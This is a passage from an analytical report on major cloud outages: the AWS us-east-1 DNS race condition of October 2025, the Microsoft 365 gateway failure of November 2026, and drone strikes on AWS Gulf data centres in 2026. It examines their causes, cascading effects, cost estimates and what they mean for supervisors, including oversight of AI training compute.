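5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now in use, and every numeric address under DynamoDB's name disappears with it.

This left an empty record that the Enactors could not repair, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition because it appears only when processes happen to run in a certain order. Younas (2025) reproduced a simplified version with a model checker, a tool that searches through the possible orders of events for one that breaks a rule. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) built on that work. The error appeared only when the model split an Enactor's job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, instead of treating the job as one indivisible action. With separate steps, the system's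 state could change between the check and the update.

### How the failure spread

AWS's own services lost access to the DynamoDB database at the same time as its customers. The longest after-effects were in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's DropletWorkflow Manager keeps track of the physical servers that host these machines. It holds a temporary lease on each server, which it must renew by checking the server every few minutes. These checks rely on DynamoDB, so they failed and leases gradually expired across the region. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 does not start new ones on a server without a lease. It therefore rejected customers' requests with "insufficient capacity" errors even though it had servers that it could not use.

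When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the retries lengthened the queue until the manager could make no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before clearing the queues by limiting incoming requests and restarting the manager's machines.

New virtual machines could then start, but many had no working network connection. Network Manager, the system that sends each new machine its network settings, had hours of delayed updates to work through.

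The unconnected machines then disrupted Amazon's Network Load Balancers, which regularly check the machines behind them and stop sending traffic to any that seem unhealthy. Where network settings had not arrived, checks alternated between failing and passing, so healthy capacity kept dropping out of service and coming back. The extra work overloaded the checking system, which began to remove capacity from entire zones, leaving some customers with too few machines to carry their traffic. Failed checks also led AWS to shut down some of the machines behind Lambda, which runs small programs on demand, at a time when replacements were hard to start.

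The table gives the main times from Amazon's report, in US Pacific time. London was eight hours ahead.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the record as the cause |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records; customers can reconnect by 2:40 |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit requests and start restarting the lease manager |
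| 5:28 am | All servers have leases again |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects the load balancers' failing health checks |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic removal of zones, and healthy capacity returns |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | EC2 works normally |
| 2:20 pm | The last container services recover, and the event ends |

The DNS fault lasted two hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the total. Engineers spent the rest of the time on problems the fault had left behind, most of which they had to solve in sequence. Machines had to be able to start before they could get network settings, and they needed those settings before the load balancers could stabilize. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, argues that letting traffic return faster would probably have caused new failures. It counts the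 outage as lasting more than 15 hours, until 3:01 pm, when AWS announced that all services were back to normal.

Some customers of Redshift, a service for analysing data, waited longer. Redshift automatically tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but could not start the replacements. AWS finished repairing the last affected clusters at 4:05 am on October 21, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

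### Why extra zones did not help

Availability zones protect customers against fires, floods and power cuts, but this fault was in a record that all the zones shared. DynamoDB is a regional service that spreads data over several zones and gives customers one name to connect to. Amazon produced a single address plan for the region because that made capacity easier to manage. When the record was empty, customers in every zone could not connect to the database. The redundant Enactors made the fault possible, since a single Enactor could not have overwritten another's plan.

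A customer's choice of zone mattered more in the second phase. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) reports that for three hours and 15 minutes, three of the region's six zones had trouble starting new machines while the other three had only minor problems. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells outage insurance, found that businesses with a fixed number of machines had less trouble in this phase than those that added machines as demand rose. This supports AWS's advice to pay for spare machines in advance. However, during the first three hours, spare machines could not help a program that needed DynamoDB.

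### Why customers outside Virginia lost service

Some of AWS's worldwide control functions are in Virginia, and Amazon's report describes several ways in which the failure crossed regional boundaries:

- Until 1:25 am, some customers could not sign in to AWS's management website for other regions.
- Until 1:20 am, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with their usual AWS credentials, because Redshift asked the permissions system in Virginia which groups a user belonged to. Amazon called this a defect.
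- Until 2:40 am, customers could not open or update support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that looks up accounts gave it wrong answers and so locked out legitimate users.

Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia arrived late.

These faults lasted less than three hours, so they cannot explain all the disruption abroad. Many foreign companies ran their own programs in Virginia or bought software from suppliers that did. Gergely attributes the region's popularity to low prices and high capacity.

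The UK tax authority, HMRC, and Lloyds Banking Group had problems during the outage, although AWS has had a UK region since 2016. In Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office*, the Forrester analyst Brent Ellis said that at least part of their systems probably depended on Virginia, either by their own choice or through a software supplier. When the magazine asked AWS about HMRC, AWS referred it to the tax authority. Under AWS's "shared responsibility" model, customers are responsible for how they combine its services. That is reasonable when a customer chooses the region, but less so when a supplier chooses it without the customer's knowledge.

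### Banks and AI services

The outage began at 7:48 am London time on a Monday. The Independent reported problems at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which belong to the same group, and cited 6,925 complaints about Lloyds at 9:31 am on Downdetector, a website where users report faults. In Australia, customers of ANZ bank had trouble on and off for much of the day, according to Retail Banker International. MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem* also lists a London Stock Exchange Group data feed among the affected services.

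In the United States, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the trading app Robinhood blamed AWS, as The Irish Times' *Many websites down amid Amazon cloud outage* (2025) reported. The evidence of problems at the payment services Venmo and Chime came from users' complaints. Coinbase said that "all funds are safe", according to The National (2025). These accounts mostly describe customers who could not log in, pay or trade. They do not describe banks unable to settle with one another, which would have threatened the financial system more.

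Perplexity, an AI search company, is the best-documented case among AI services. Its chief executive called the root cause "an AWS issue". SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) also lists ChatGPT and Amazon's assistant Alexa+ as disrupted. OpenAI rented most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so if AWS did cause ChatGPT's trouble, the failure was probably in a supporting service rather than the machines that ran the model.

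### Counting the people and companies affected

Downdetector's counts grew through the day and afterwards. MPA reported 6.5 million complaints about more than 1,000 companies, and Salina Post (2025) reported over 11 million about more than 2,500. By December, the total was more than 17 million, according to figures from the research firm Ookla that Malinga (2025) reports in *Biggest outages of 2025*. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* (2025) still gave 4 million users and 1,000 companies.

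None of these figures is a count of people. Ookla added up the complaints about all affected services, so it would count someone who reported Snapchat, Roblox and a bank three times and miss anyone who reported nothing. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) nevertheless reported the total as 17 million users. The counts are more useful for comparing outages. The second-largest outage in Ookla's data for the year, at Sony's PlayStation Network, produced 3.9 million complaints, less than a quarter as many.

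Estimates of the number of organisations affected also measure different things. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated nearly 70,000, including over 2,000 large ones, from a model of who uses which cloud services. Parametrix, which monitors 7,000 software and cloud providers, observed disruption at about 30% of them, or roughly 2,100. This was almost twice the share it recorded when a Google Cloud region failed in June 2025. But the 30% includes disruptions of any severity, and technology providers are more likely than most businesses to use AWS directly.

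### What the outage cost

The estimates of financial loss differ by a factor of thousands, partly because some cover only insured losses.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $38 million to $581 million | Insured losses worldwide |
| Parametrix | $500 million to $650 million | Losses of US companies |
| Tenscope, a design agency | About $75 million an hour | Eight companies, mainly Amazon |
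| Unnamed experts | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "Economic impact" |

CyberCube published its range for insured losses three days after the outage and expected the total to be near the lower end. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) took that to mean about $40 million. The upper end is hard to believe, since insurers would have to pay about as much as Parametrix estimates all American companies lost.

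Insured losses should be much smaller than total losses. Cyber policies commonly pay for interruptions only after a waiting period, which Parametrix puts at 8 to 12 hours, so a company that recovered when DynamoDB did would receive nothing. Policies may also cap payments for a supplier's failure, as Actuarial Review notes. CyberCube expected some customers to accept compensation from AWS or decide not to bother with a claim. If insurers pay $40 million, they will cover only 6% to 8% of Parametrix's estimate of the total loss, which excludes foreign companies.

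Parametrix's estimate is the most useful of the four because it is based on measured downtime and when it occurred. The worst phase came at night in the United States, which reduced the cost. But Parametrix has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells insurance policies that pay out without a long waiting period. Its estimates are probably better for comparing outages than as exact totals. It put US losses from the faulty CrowdStrike security update of July 2024 at over $5 billion, so by its estimates the AWS outage cost roughly a tenth as much.

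The other two estimates are much weaker. According to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour*, Tenscope attributed $72.8 million of its hourly figure to Amazon. Amazon's worldwide sales in 2024 were about $638 billion, or $72.8 million an hour. The estimate therefore seems to assume that Amazon sold nothing anywhere during the outage and that no customer bought later instead.

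CU Boulder (2025) repeated the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars without naming the experts behind it. The US economy produces about $80 billion of goods and services a day, so at that figure a 15-hour outage, during which most businesses kept working, would have destroyed more than two days of American output.

### Amazon's changes and the engineers' doubts

Amazon switched off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, tests of the lease manager's recovery, and better control of incoming work when queues grow long. Amazon's list of changes does not include moving any worldwide control functions out of Virginia.

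By a test from the engineer Paul Tagliamonte, the fault was in Amazon's software for updating DNS records, though many people blamed DNS itself. APNIC's *Is it really always the DNS?* (2025) quotes the test: if the explanation still works with any other table of names and addresses in place of DNS, DNS was not the cause.

*DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the race condition only exposed the real bug, which was that all three Enactors stopped working after the deletion. If they had kept working, one of them would soon have applied a new plan and the outage would have been brief. Amazon's report covers the stoppage in one sentence, and an hour-long conference talk about the outage covered it in 12 seconds, with the explanation that the code could not handle a missing plan. If the paper is right, deleting the same record by mistake could have caused the same outage.

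This criticism is strong because it affects whether the promised repair is enough. Removing the race would prevent one cause of an empty record, but the Enactors also need to recover from an empty record whatever the cause. Amazon's "additional protections" may include that, though the report does not make it clear. Gergely also had questions, including why the first Enactor was slow and whether the Enactors had ever got out of order like this before.

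### Are large providers still more reliable?

Cloud companies and many of their customers argue that a hyperscaler fails less often than a firm's own data centre. The October outage does not refute this. A customer who lost service only in the first phase, and had no other outages that year, had service for 99.97% of the year. For a customer who was down for the full 14.5 hours and had no other outages, the figure was 99.83%. Banks that run their own systems have outages too. Retail Banker International reports that failures at Barclays, HSBC and other UK banks in early 2025 disrupted payments for hundreds of thousands of customers, and it attributes the failures to overloaded older systems.

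A few examples on each side can't settle the matter. A fair test would compare the hours that similar firms lost to outages before and after they moved to the cloud. In February 2025, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked banks for the number, length and causes of their IT failures over two years, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). Records like these could support this comparison if they also showed which systems ran in the cloud.

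Even if the defence is right, moving to a shared provider can make the average firm more reliable while causing many more firms to fail at once. Suppose 100 firms have their own data centres, each of which fails for 20 hours a year, independently of the others. The firms all move to one provider, which fails for only 10 hours a year but takes all of them down together. Each firm's downtime halves, and the total falls from 2,000 firm-hours a year to 1,000. But before the move, five or more firms would have been down at the same time for only about two minutes a year, and now all 100 are down together for 10 hours. The example is extreme, because firms' own systems share some causes of failure and no AWS outage affects every customer.

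For financial supervisors, the second result can matter more. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the Bank of England thinks an outage at a single firm is not necessarily a risk to financial stability, but simultaneous failures at several organisations could be. The defence is therefore a good one for a bank deciding where to run its systems, but it doesn't resolve the concern of a supervisor responsible for all the banks.

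The way providers achieve reliability is also a cause of large joint failures. *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) argues that automation removes common faults but makes systems more complex, which creates rarer and more severe ones. Health checks normally protect customers from broken machines, but in October they took working machines out of service. Amazon plans to limit such removals, using more automation. The post does not object to this, but recommends that providers invest as much in preparing for failures that nobody has predicted, for example by giving engineers more manual controls like the one they used at 9:36 am.

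AWS has had such failures repeatedly. It lists 18 public reports on major incidents since 2011, at least 11 of them about Northern Virginia or its US East region. In several cases, the trouble began in a system that other AWS services used. In September 2015, that system was DynamoDB itself, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. In December 2021, it was an internal network that carried monitoring, internal DNS and parts of EC2's control plane (AWS, 2021). In July 2024, a fault in an internal part of the data-streaming service Kinesis disrupted Lambda, Redshift and several other services for nearly seven hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024). The list can't be used to estimate a failure rate for a typical customer, because it includes only incidents with a broad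 impact.

After the October outage, engineers discussed leaving the public cloud or running in several regions (InfoQ, 2025). Running in several regions would have helped customers whose programs could switch to a copy of the database outside Virginia. But AWS believes that most customers can meet their goals in one region, and warns that using more is difficult. Copies in other regions lag slightly behind, so a customer who switches may lose the latest data. Keeping the copies synchronised avoids this, but slows the program down and makes it depend on both regions. Staff also have to practise the switch regularly.

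## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On November 12 and 13, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for much of a day. Exchange Online is part of Microsoft 365, a package of office software that also includes Teams for chat and meetings, OneDrive and SharePoint for files, and the AI assistant Copilot. A defect in an update from July made the servers that handle incoming connections freeze under heavy load, and the failure spread around the world in less than two hours. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

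In the Amazon outage of October 2025, some customers limited the damage because they already had enough machines running. Microsoft 365 customers buy finished software, so they could not add machines and had to rely on Microsoft's safeguards, several of which failed.

### Why testing missed the defect

Users connect to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services through a networking gateway, a large group of servers that receive and forward their requests. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix written only for these servers, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's final report, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, describes the defect as specific to a configuration that Exchange Online uses and absent from standard Windows.

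Microsoft had explained the mechanism in a preliminary report on November 15, which buckleyPLANET's *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) summarises. The fix caused "lock contention" inside a Windows process. A lock lets only one processor core at a time change a piece of shared data, while the other cores wait. Under certain loads, the contention used up the server's processing capacity and memory, and the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more cores.

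A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each busy core needs the lock 2% of the time. On a test machine with 16 busy cores, the lock is in use 32% of the time and causes little delay. On a 64-core server that is 60% busy, the lock is in use 77% of the time, which still works. When the server is about 78% busy, the lock is in use all the time. At 80%, the cores would need the lock 102% of the time, so requests pile up until the server freezes.

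In this example, no amount of traffic on the 16-core machine would reveal the defect, and the larger server would run normally until the load rose by about a third. Microsoft's labs tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores. According to Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026), Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, added that the simulated traffic did not match real conditions either.

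### Three conditions on one day

Three things raised the load on each server on November 12. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. At 01:07 UTC, an automated system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that Exchange Online used, a step Microsoft describes as routine. Then North American demand reached its daily peak.

The three conditions can be combined in the same invented example of 100 servers, each 60% busy. With 14 out of service, the other 86 are about 70% busy. If Teams adds a tenth to the total load, they are 77% busy, just under the limit. If peak demand adds another 5%, they reach 81% and begin to freeze. If any one of the three conditions were absent, the servers would stay below 78%.

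In the final report, Microsoft similarly calls the combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. That is a fair account of why servers began to fail, but it does not explain why the failure became worldwide or lasted so long.

Microsoft changed its explanation several times. It first blamed a problem that made servers fail automated health checks, and said that increased traffic was not the cause. It then blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade and a recent network change, according to statements collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026). In its preliminary report, Microsoft identified the July defect and attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before. In its final report, it attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance.

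The last revision matters because a provider chooses when to do maintenance, and could postpone it or keep other traffic off the gateway until it is finished. A supervisor who had only the preliminary report might have treated the missing capacity as bad luck.

### How rerouting spread the failure

The table gives the main times in UTC, taken from summaries by buckleyPLANET, Office Watch (*Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026) and 365Fanatic (*Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*). The 365Fanatic summary follows the final report.

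| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway used for email |
| Until 16:00 | Load climbs; scattered servers fail and automated systems compensate |
| 16:03 | Monitoring detects more connection problems |
| 16:20 | Official start of the outage |
| By about 18:20 | The failure has spread across the gateway |
| 19:00 | Microsoft pauses all software releases and configuration changes |
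| 19:20 | Engineers work out why the load on working servers is rising |
| Friday, 07:20 | Engineers begin installing the repair |
| 14:17 | Email in the browser works normally worldwide |
| 16:10 | Official end of the disruption |
| Saturday, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

When a server stops responding, the gateway sends its traffic to servers that still work. This is the right response when a few machines break, but in this case every server had the same defect. The extra traffic pushed more servers past the limit, and the gateway then redirected their traffic too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

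In the example, the 86 servers share a load that would keep 69 of them fully busy. Once 17 have frozen, the rest are overloaded even if their software works perfectly. When only 20 are left, each receives about three and a half times as much traffic as it can handle. An engineer looking at those 20 would see heavy traffic and might suspect a surge in demand or an attack. Microsoft's engineers took three hours to establish that the extra load came from the failed servers.

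The automated systems also hid early signs of the outage. Servers had been failing in some regions before 16:00, but the systems compensated so well that users noticed little. buckleyPLANET suggests that monitoring should tell staff when automation keeps repairing the same small fault. Such an alert might have warned Microsoft's engineers while most of the gateway still worked.

### Why containment and reversal failed

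Microsoft divides its capacity into units separated by "bulkheads", which should have kept the overload within one part of the gateway. A separate fault stopped them from working, and Office Watch noted on November 16 that Microsoft had not yet explained it. Without that fault, a peak in North American traffic might have caused only a regional outage.

Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps could switch away from the faulty gateway, according to buckleyPLANET, so people could still chat and hold meetings in Teams most of the time. Exchange Online, the largest service, had to stay on that gateway "for scale reasons", presumably because no other gateway had room for that much email traffic. Kelly Yeh, who runs a company that sells Microsoft services, told Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*, that failover measures should have protected customers during business hours.

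Microsoft can also limit or undo a bad change by returning to the previous version (a rollback), releasing the change to a small group first (flighting), or turning off a piece of code with a switch (a feature flag). Lamanna explained that these tools could not quickly reverse a defect that was several months old (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Engineers had to confirm the defect and write an update that restored the earlier Windows code.

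Old defects are also harder to find, because engineers usually start by looking at recent changes. buckleyPLANET advises customers who have a major incident in their own systems to look back at least 90 days. A review of exactly 90 days would have missed this defect, since the end of July was 104 days before the outage.

### Why recovery took nearly a day

Engineers spent the first 15 hours diagnosing the problem, trying other remedies and preparing the repair. In one public update, Microsoft admitted that its actions "have not provided the anticipated relief". Installing the repair and restoring service took almost nine more hours.

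Engineers could not simply restart everything, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as they came back. Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for a failure this broad. In the example, 20 restarted servers would receive the full load and freeze at once. Carrying that load safely would take 89 unrepaired servers, three more than were in service that day.

The engineers took servers out of service in groups, installed the update, restarted them and restored traffic. Some groups contained more than half of a region's servers. The engineers started with Asia-Pacific and then moved to Europe. Recovery times therefore varied, and one administrator began receiving email again after nearly 18 hours (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

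### Who lost service

The outage hit 74 countries, according to Constantin. Reuters' *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) reported that it disrupted governments from Australia and Japan to the United States, delayed trading firms and interrupted airlines' communications. Press reports collected by Tsai also list hospitals, police departments and schools among those affected. Some doctors could not send patients important news about medication changes. The outage ran from 01:20 on Friday to 01:10 on Saturday, Tokyo time, so Japanese offices lost most of a working day because of a peak in American demand.

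According to Office Watch, emails were delayed but not lost, because Microsoft gave incoming messages extra time to arrive. That limits the harm for most correspondence, but it helps less with urgent messages, such as one about a medication dose due that day or an order to sell shares.

The outage also disrupted Copilot and the connectors that let ChatGPT and Claude search a user's Microsoft email and files. Such connectors use programming interfaces, and 365Fanatic lists the interfaces to Exchange mailboxes among the routes that failed. Users of ChatGPT and Claude lost a source of information, but the models could still answer questions that didn't depend on it.

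Microsoft's list of affected services doesn't include any that rent out AI chips. A training run mostly moves data between chips and storage inside a data centre, and doesn't need an email gateway. The outage is therefore good evidence about shared failure in office software, but it doesn't show that a similar fault would stop the training of a model on Microsoft's machines. Rented AI capacity could also fail all at once if many servers run the same defective software, but the outage might be quite different in size and length.

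### Security tools that failed with the service

The affected services included Defender, which detects attacks; Purview, which companies use to control and audit their data; and Intune, which manages employees' computers and phones. TechCrunch, quoted by Tsai, reported that the outage knocked out Defender and kept administrators from using Intune's dashboards. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) raises the concern that critical security alerts may not have reached customers. Microsoft says most services other than Exchange stayed largely online, so many customers probably lost only part of their protection.

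Even during a partial loss, an administrator who receives no alerts can't tell whether nothing has happened or the alerts haven't arrived. An attacker could also exploit an outage, or cause one in order to hide something else.

The same problem would affect oversight through the cloud if a provider ran the monitoring on the systems it was meant to monitor. The effect would depend on the task, and it would be small for a count of chip-hours, because a one-day gap covers only about 3% of a 29-day training run and local meters could store the figures and send them later.

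Late information is much less useful for preventing theft. The half-trained 16-terabyte model described earlier would take about 21 minutes to copy over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, so a thief could finish long before monitoring returned. An authority that wanted to stop a run would also need a way to reach the provider's staff without relying on the provider's email.

A regulator could require providers to send reports through a separate system, preferably on another company's machines. The monitor could also send a signal every few minutes, so that a missing signal would raise an alarm. However, the other company might learn something about the customer unless the provider encrypted the reports, and the two systems could still depend on the same supplier.

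Customers face a similar difficulty in finding out what went wrong. Microsoft publishes its full incident reports in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, a website for customers' administrators. In March 2026, a smaller outage kept some North American users out of that site, according to Microsoft's notice *MO1245624* (2026).

### Earlier outages with similar faults

On October 29, 2025, nine days after the Amazon outage, Microsoft had a failure in Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to Microsoft's own services and to those of its cloud customers. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) attributes the failure to an inadvertent configuration change. A protective check should have blocked the change, but a software defect let it through. In the November 2026 outage, too, a safeguard failed when the problem it was meant to guard against occurred.

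The disruption to Microsoft 365 lasted eight hours and 20 minutes, according to the times in Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025). Microsoft's earlier notice on the same incident lists Intune and Entra, which checks users' identities when they sign in, among the affected services. Engineers reloaded configurations and returned traffic gradually to avoid overloading services as they recovered. This outage was about a third as long as the one in 2026, perhaps partly because engineers can find and reverse a change made the same day more easily than one made in July.

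Two smaller outages in 2026 look like warnings in hindsight. In January, maintenance reduced the capacity of some North American infrastructure, and the remaining machines could not handle the load, according to a notice reproduced by Excel Micro (2026). Microsoft promised to review its load thresholds. In the March outage, automated recovery did not work as expected, and Microsoft promised to investigate. The notices do not show that these incidents involved the same gateway or faults, but Microsoft had recent experience of both problems before they occurred together on a much larger scale.

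### Microsoft's "Code Red"

Microsoft responded with an internal programme called "Code Red", which makes work on the outage the engineering organisation's top priority. *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) draws on memos that Reuters obtained. Jason Henderson, who runs the engineering group behind Microsoft 365, told staff that no incident in Exchange Online's history had disrupted customers more. In the memos, Microsoft admits weaknesses in its crisis management as well as its technology. It now aims to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour.

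That target is ambitious, because in November engineers needed three hours just to understand why the load was rising. Meeting it would probably require bulkheads that work and a tested way to restart the whole gateway under full demand, since engineers are unlikely to write and install a new Windows update in an hour. According to 365Fanatic, some of the steps in the final report run into 2027 and others have no date.

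Some people also blame a loss of expertise. Goodwins, a commentator interviewed by Al Jazeera, said that many of the engineers who built Microsoft's systems had left and taken their knowledge with them. That could help explain the slow diagnosis, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the causes Microsoft has published. The company has said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused the outage.

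Commercial pressure on Microsoft to make these repairs may be weak. The blogger Nick Heer, quoted by Tsai, observed that the largest falls in Microsoft's share price that week came before the outage, and that the company was unlikely to lose many customers. An organisation that keeps its email, files, meetings and security tools with one provider would need months to leave. Microsoft does have a reputation to protect, and governments are large customers with some bargaining power. But even a customer that pays a great deal can't easily inspect the gateway or test the bulkheads on its own.

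## Drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2026

In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Later attacks took the whole Bahrain region offline, and in September Amazon announced that it could not recover some customers' data. The large outages of October 2025 and November 2026 each ended within about a day, once engineers had corrected faulty software, but in the Gulf engineers had to repair or replace damaged buildings in a war zone. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre.

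### The strikes and the damage

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in late February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American military bases. According to Amazon's updates on the UAE, reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), "objects" hit a data centre in one of the region's three availability zones at about 4:30 pm local time on March 1 and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the building's power, including its generators. About 17 hours later, a second zone lost power. One of Bahrain's three zones failed at almost the same time, according to the updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

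Amazon first reported the trouble as local power problems. It confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours later, according to The Stack. Drones had hit two UAE sites directly, and a strike near the Bahrain site had disabled it. The strikes damaged structures and power supplies, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The delay mattered because Amazon had spent the first day advising customers to use the UAE's other zones, which is good advice during a power cut but not during an air campaign. One of those zones soon failed.

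The table lists the events up to September. The later dates come from Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026), Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) and Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | First UAE zone loses power after a strike and fire |
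| March 2 | Second UAE zone and one Bahrain zone lose power |
| March 23 | Drone activity disrupts Bahrain again |
| Early April | Second Bahrain zone fails, and the region goes offline |
| April 30 | Amazon expects repairs in both regions to take several months |
| September 15 | Amazon gives up on data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone |

Around 60 AWS services were down in the region on March 1, according to 404 Media. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that Amazon still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted at the end of April. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, though the bank blamed a regional IT disruption and did not name AWS. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* also lists payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the affected services.

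Amazon said most customers had moved to other regions before the losses became permanent. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that in Bahrain the company had "exhausted every option" for restoring the rest. In the UAE, it was still working on the other two zones, including one that had run normally in March. Amazon promised an update on the UAE within months and on Bahrain in early 2027.

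Outage databases can badly understate an event like this. IsDown classes the UAE outage as "minor", and Pingoru lists the Bahrain outage as resolved after 50 days, almost five months before Amazon gave up on recovering the data. A supervisor would have to ask the provider and its customers for an accurate record.

Amazon waived all usage charges in the two regions for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026). That cost is about 1% of AWS's average monthly revenue in the following quarter. Rebuilding will cost more, but even if the damage is a small loss for a hyperscaler, it can ruin a customer whose only records were in Bahrain.

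### Why three zones were not enough

Separate zones protect customers well against accidents, which seldom disable two sites at once. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes a power failure in London in October 2026 that began in only one of Google's three zones there. Amazon designed its file storage service, S3, to survive the total loss of one zone, and S3 kept working normally after the first strike. When the second zone went down, customers' attempts to store and retrieve files failed at high rates.

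An attacker has a reason to hit the second zone after the first, and the same drones can reach both. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of destruction in any year. If the only cause is independent accidents, the chance of losing at least two zones in one year is about 0.03%. Now suppose the only cause is war, which has a 2% chance of breaking out each year and would give each zone an independent 50% chance of destruction. Each zone's risk is still 1%, but the chance of losing at least two is also 1%, more than 30 times higher than with accidents. An attacker who aimed at several zones would raise that chance further.

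Customers could not fully use the surviving UAE zone either. For a time nobody could start new machines anywhere in the region, and the management website and command-line tools also failed when the second zone went down. Amazon later allowed some new machines but limited the number until it had enough capacity. As in October 2025, customers who already had spare machines running did better, provided their programs did not need S3 or DynamoDB.

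### Moving to another region

Amazon urged customers to restore their systems from back-ups in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) describes how the software company instead moved Konnect, its service for managing traffic between programs, from the UAE to nearby Bahrain on March 2. Important AWS services in Bahrain did not respond at first. Most functions were back that night, but three days later engineers found address records that still pointed to the UAE. Bahrain then failed too, and on April 2 Kong declared an indefinite outage and told customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States.

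Kong had a second region and engineers who could switch to it, but that region was within reach of the same attacker. It helped that Kong had designed the gateways that carry customers' traffic to work without Konnect's control plane, and Kong reported no effect on that traffic through late March.

On March 2, Amazon began advising customers in Bahrain to copy their data out of the region. By March 26, customers could no longer modify databases run there by the software company MongoDB, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). By April 1, they could not run the databases, move them or restore them from back-ups.

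A little over three weeks is enough time to move a lot of data, since 1,000 terabytes takes just over nine days at 10 gigabits per second. But the customer also needs machines at the destination, and many customers may want them at once. On the first day of the UAE outage, demand had already lengthened waits for new machines in the undamaged zones. The hardest part may be deciding to pay for a move while two of the region's three zones still work.

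### Customers who had to keep data in one country

Some customers could not follow Amazon's advice without breaking data-location rules, which require certain organisations, often banks and hospitals, to keep records inside a country. AWS had only one region each in the UAE and Bahrain, so a customer under a strict rule had no other AWS region to use. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes a choice between keeping all data local, where a missile could destroy it, and keeping a copy in a city such as London or Frankfurt, which could lead to a heavy fine. It suggests that governments may eventually have to permit foreign back-ups.

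SC Media's *Cloud resilience model invalidated by systemic threats* (2026) recommends keeping data in its home country and moving only the processing. This would work if a region lost its computers but kept its storage, though it would not have saved data held only in Bahrain. A second provider in the same country would satisfy the law but leave both copies exposed to the same war.

A government could instead let organisations keep an encrypted copy abroad and hold the keys themselves. The foreign host could not read the records, which would meet much of the purpose of a data-location rule. But a bank would have to decrypt the copy on foreign machines to run from it, so the law would also need an emergency exception, preferably agreed before a war.

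### Could an AI training run move?

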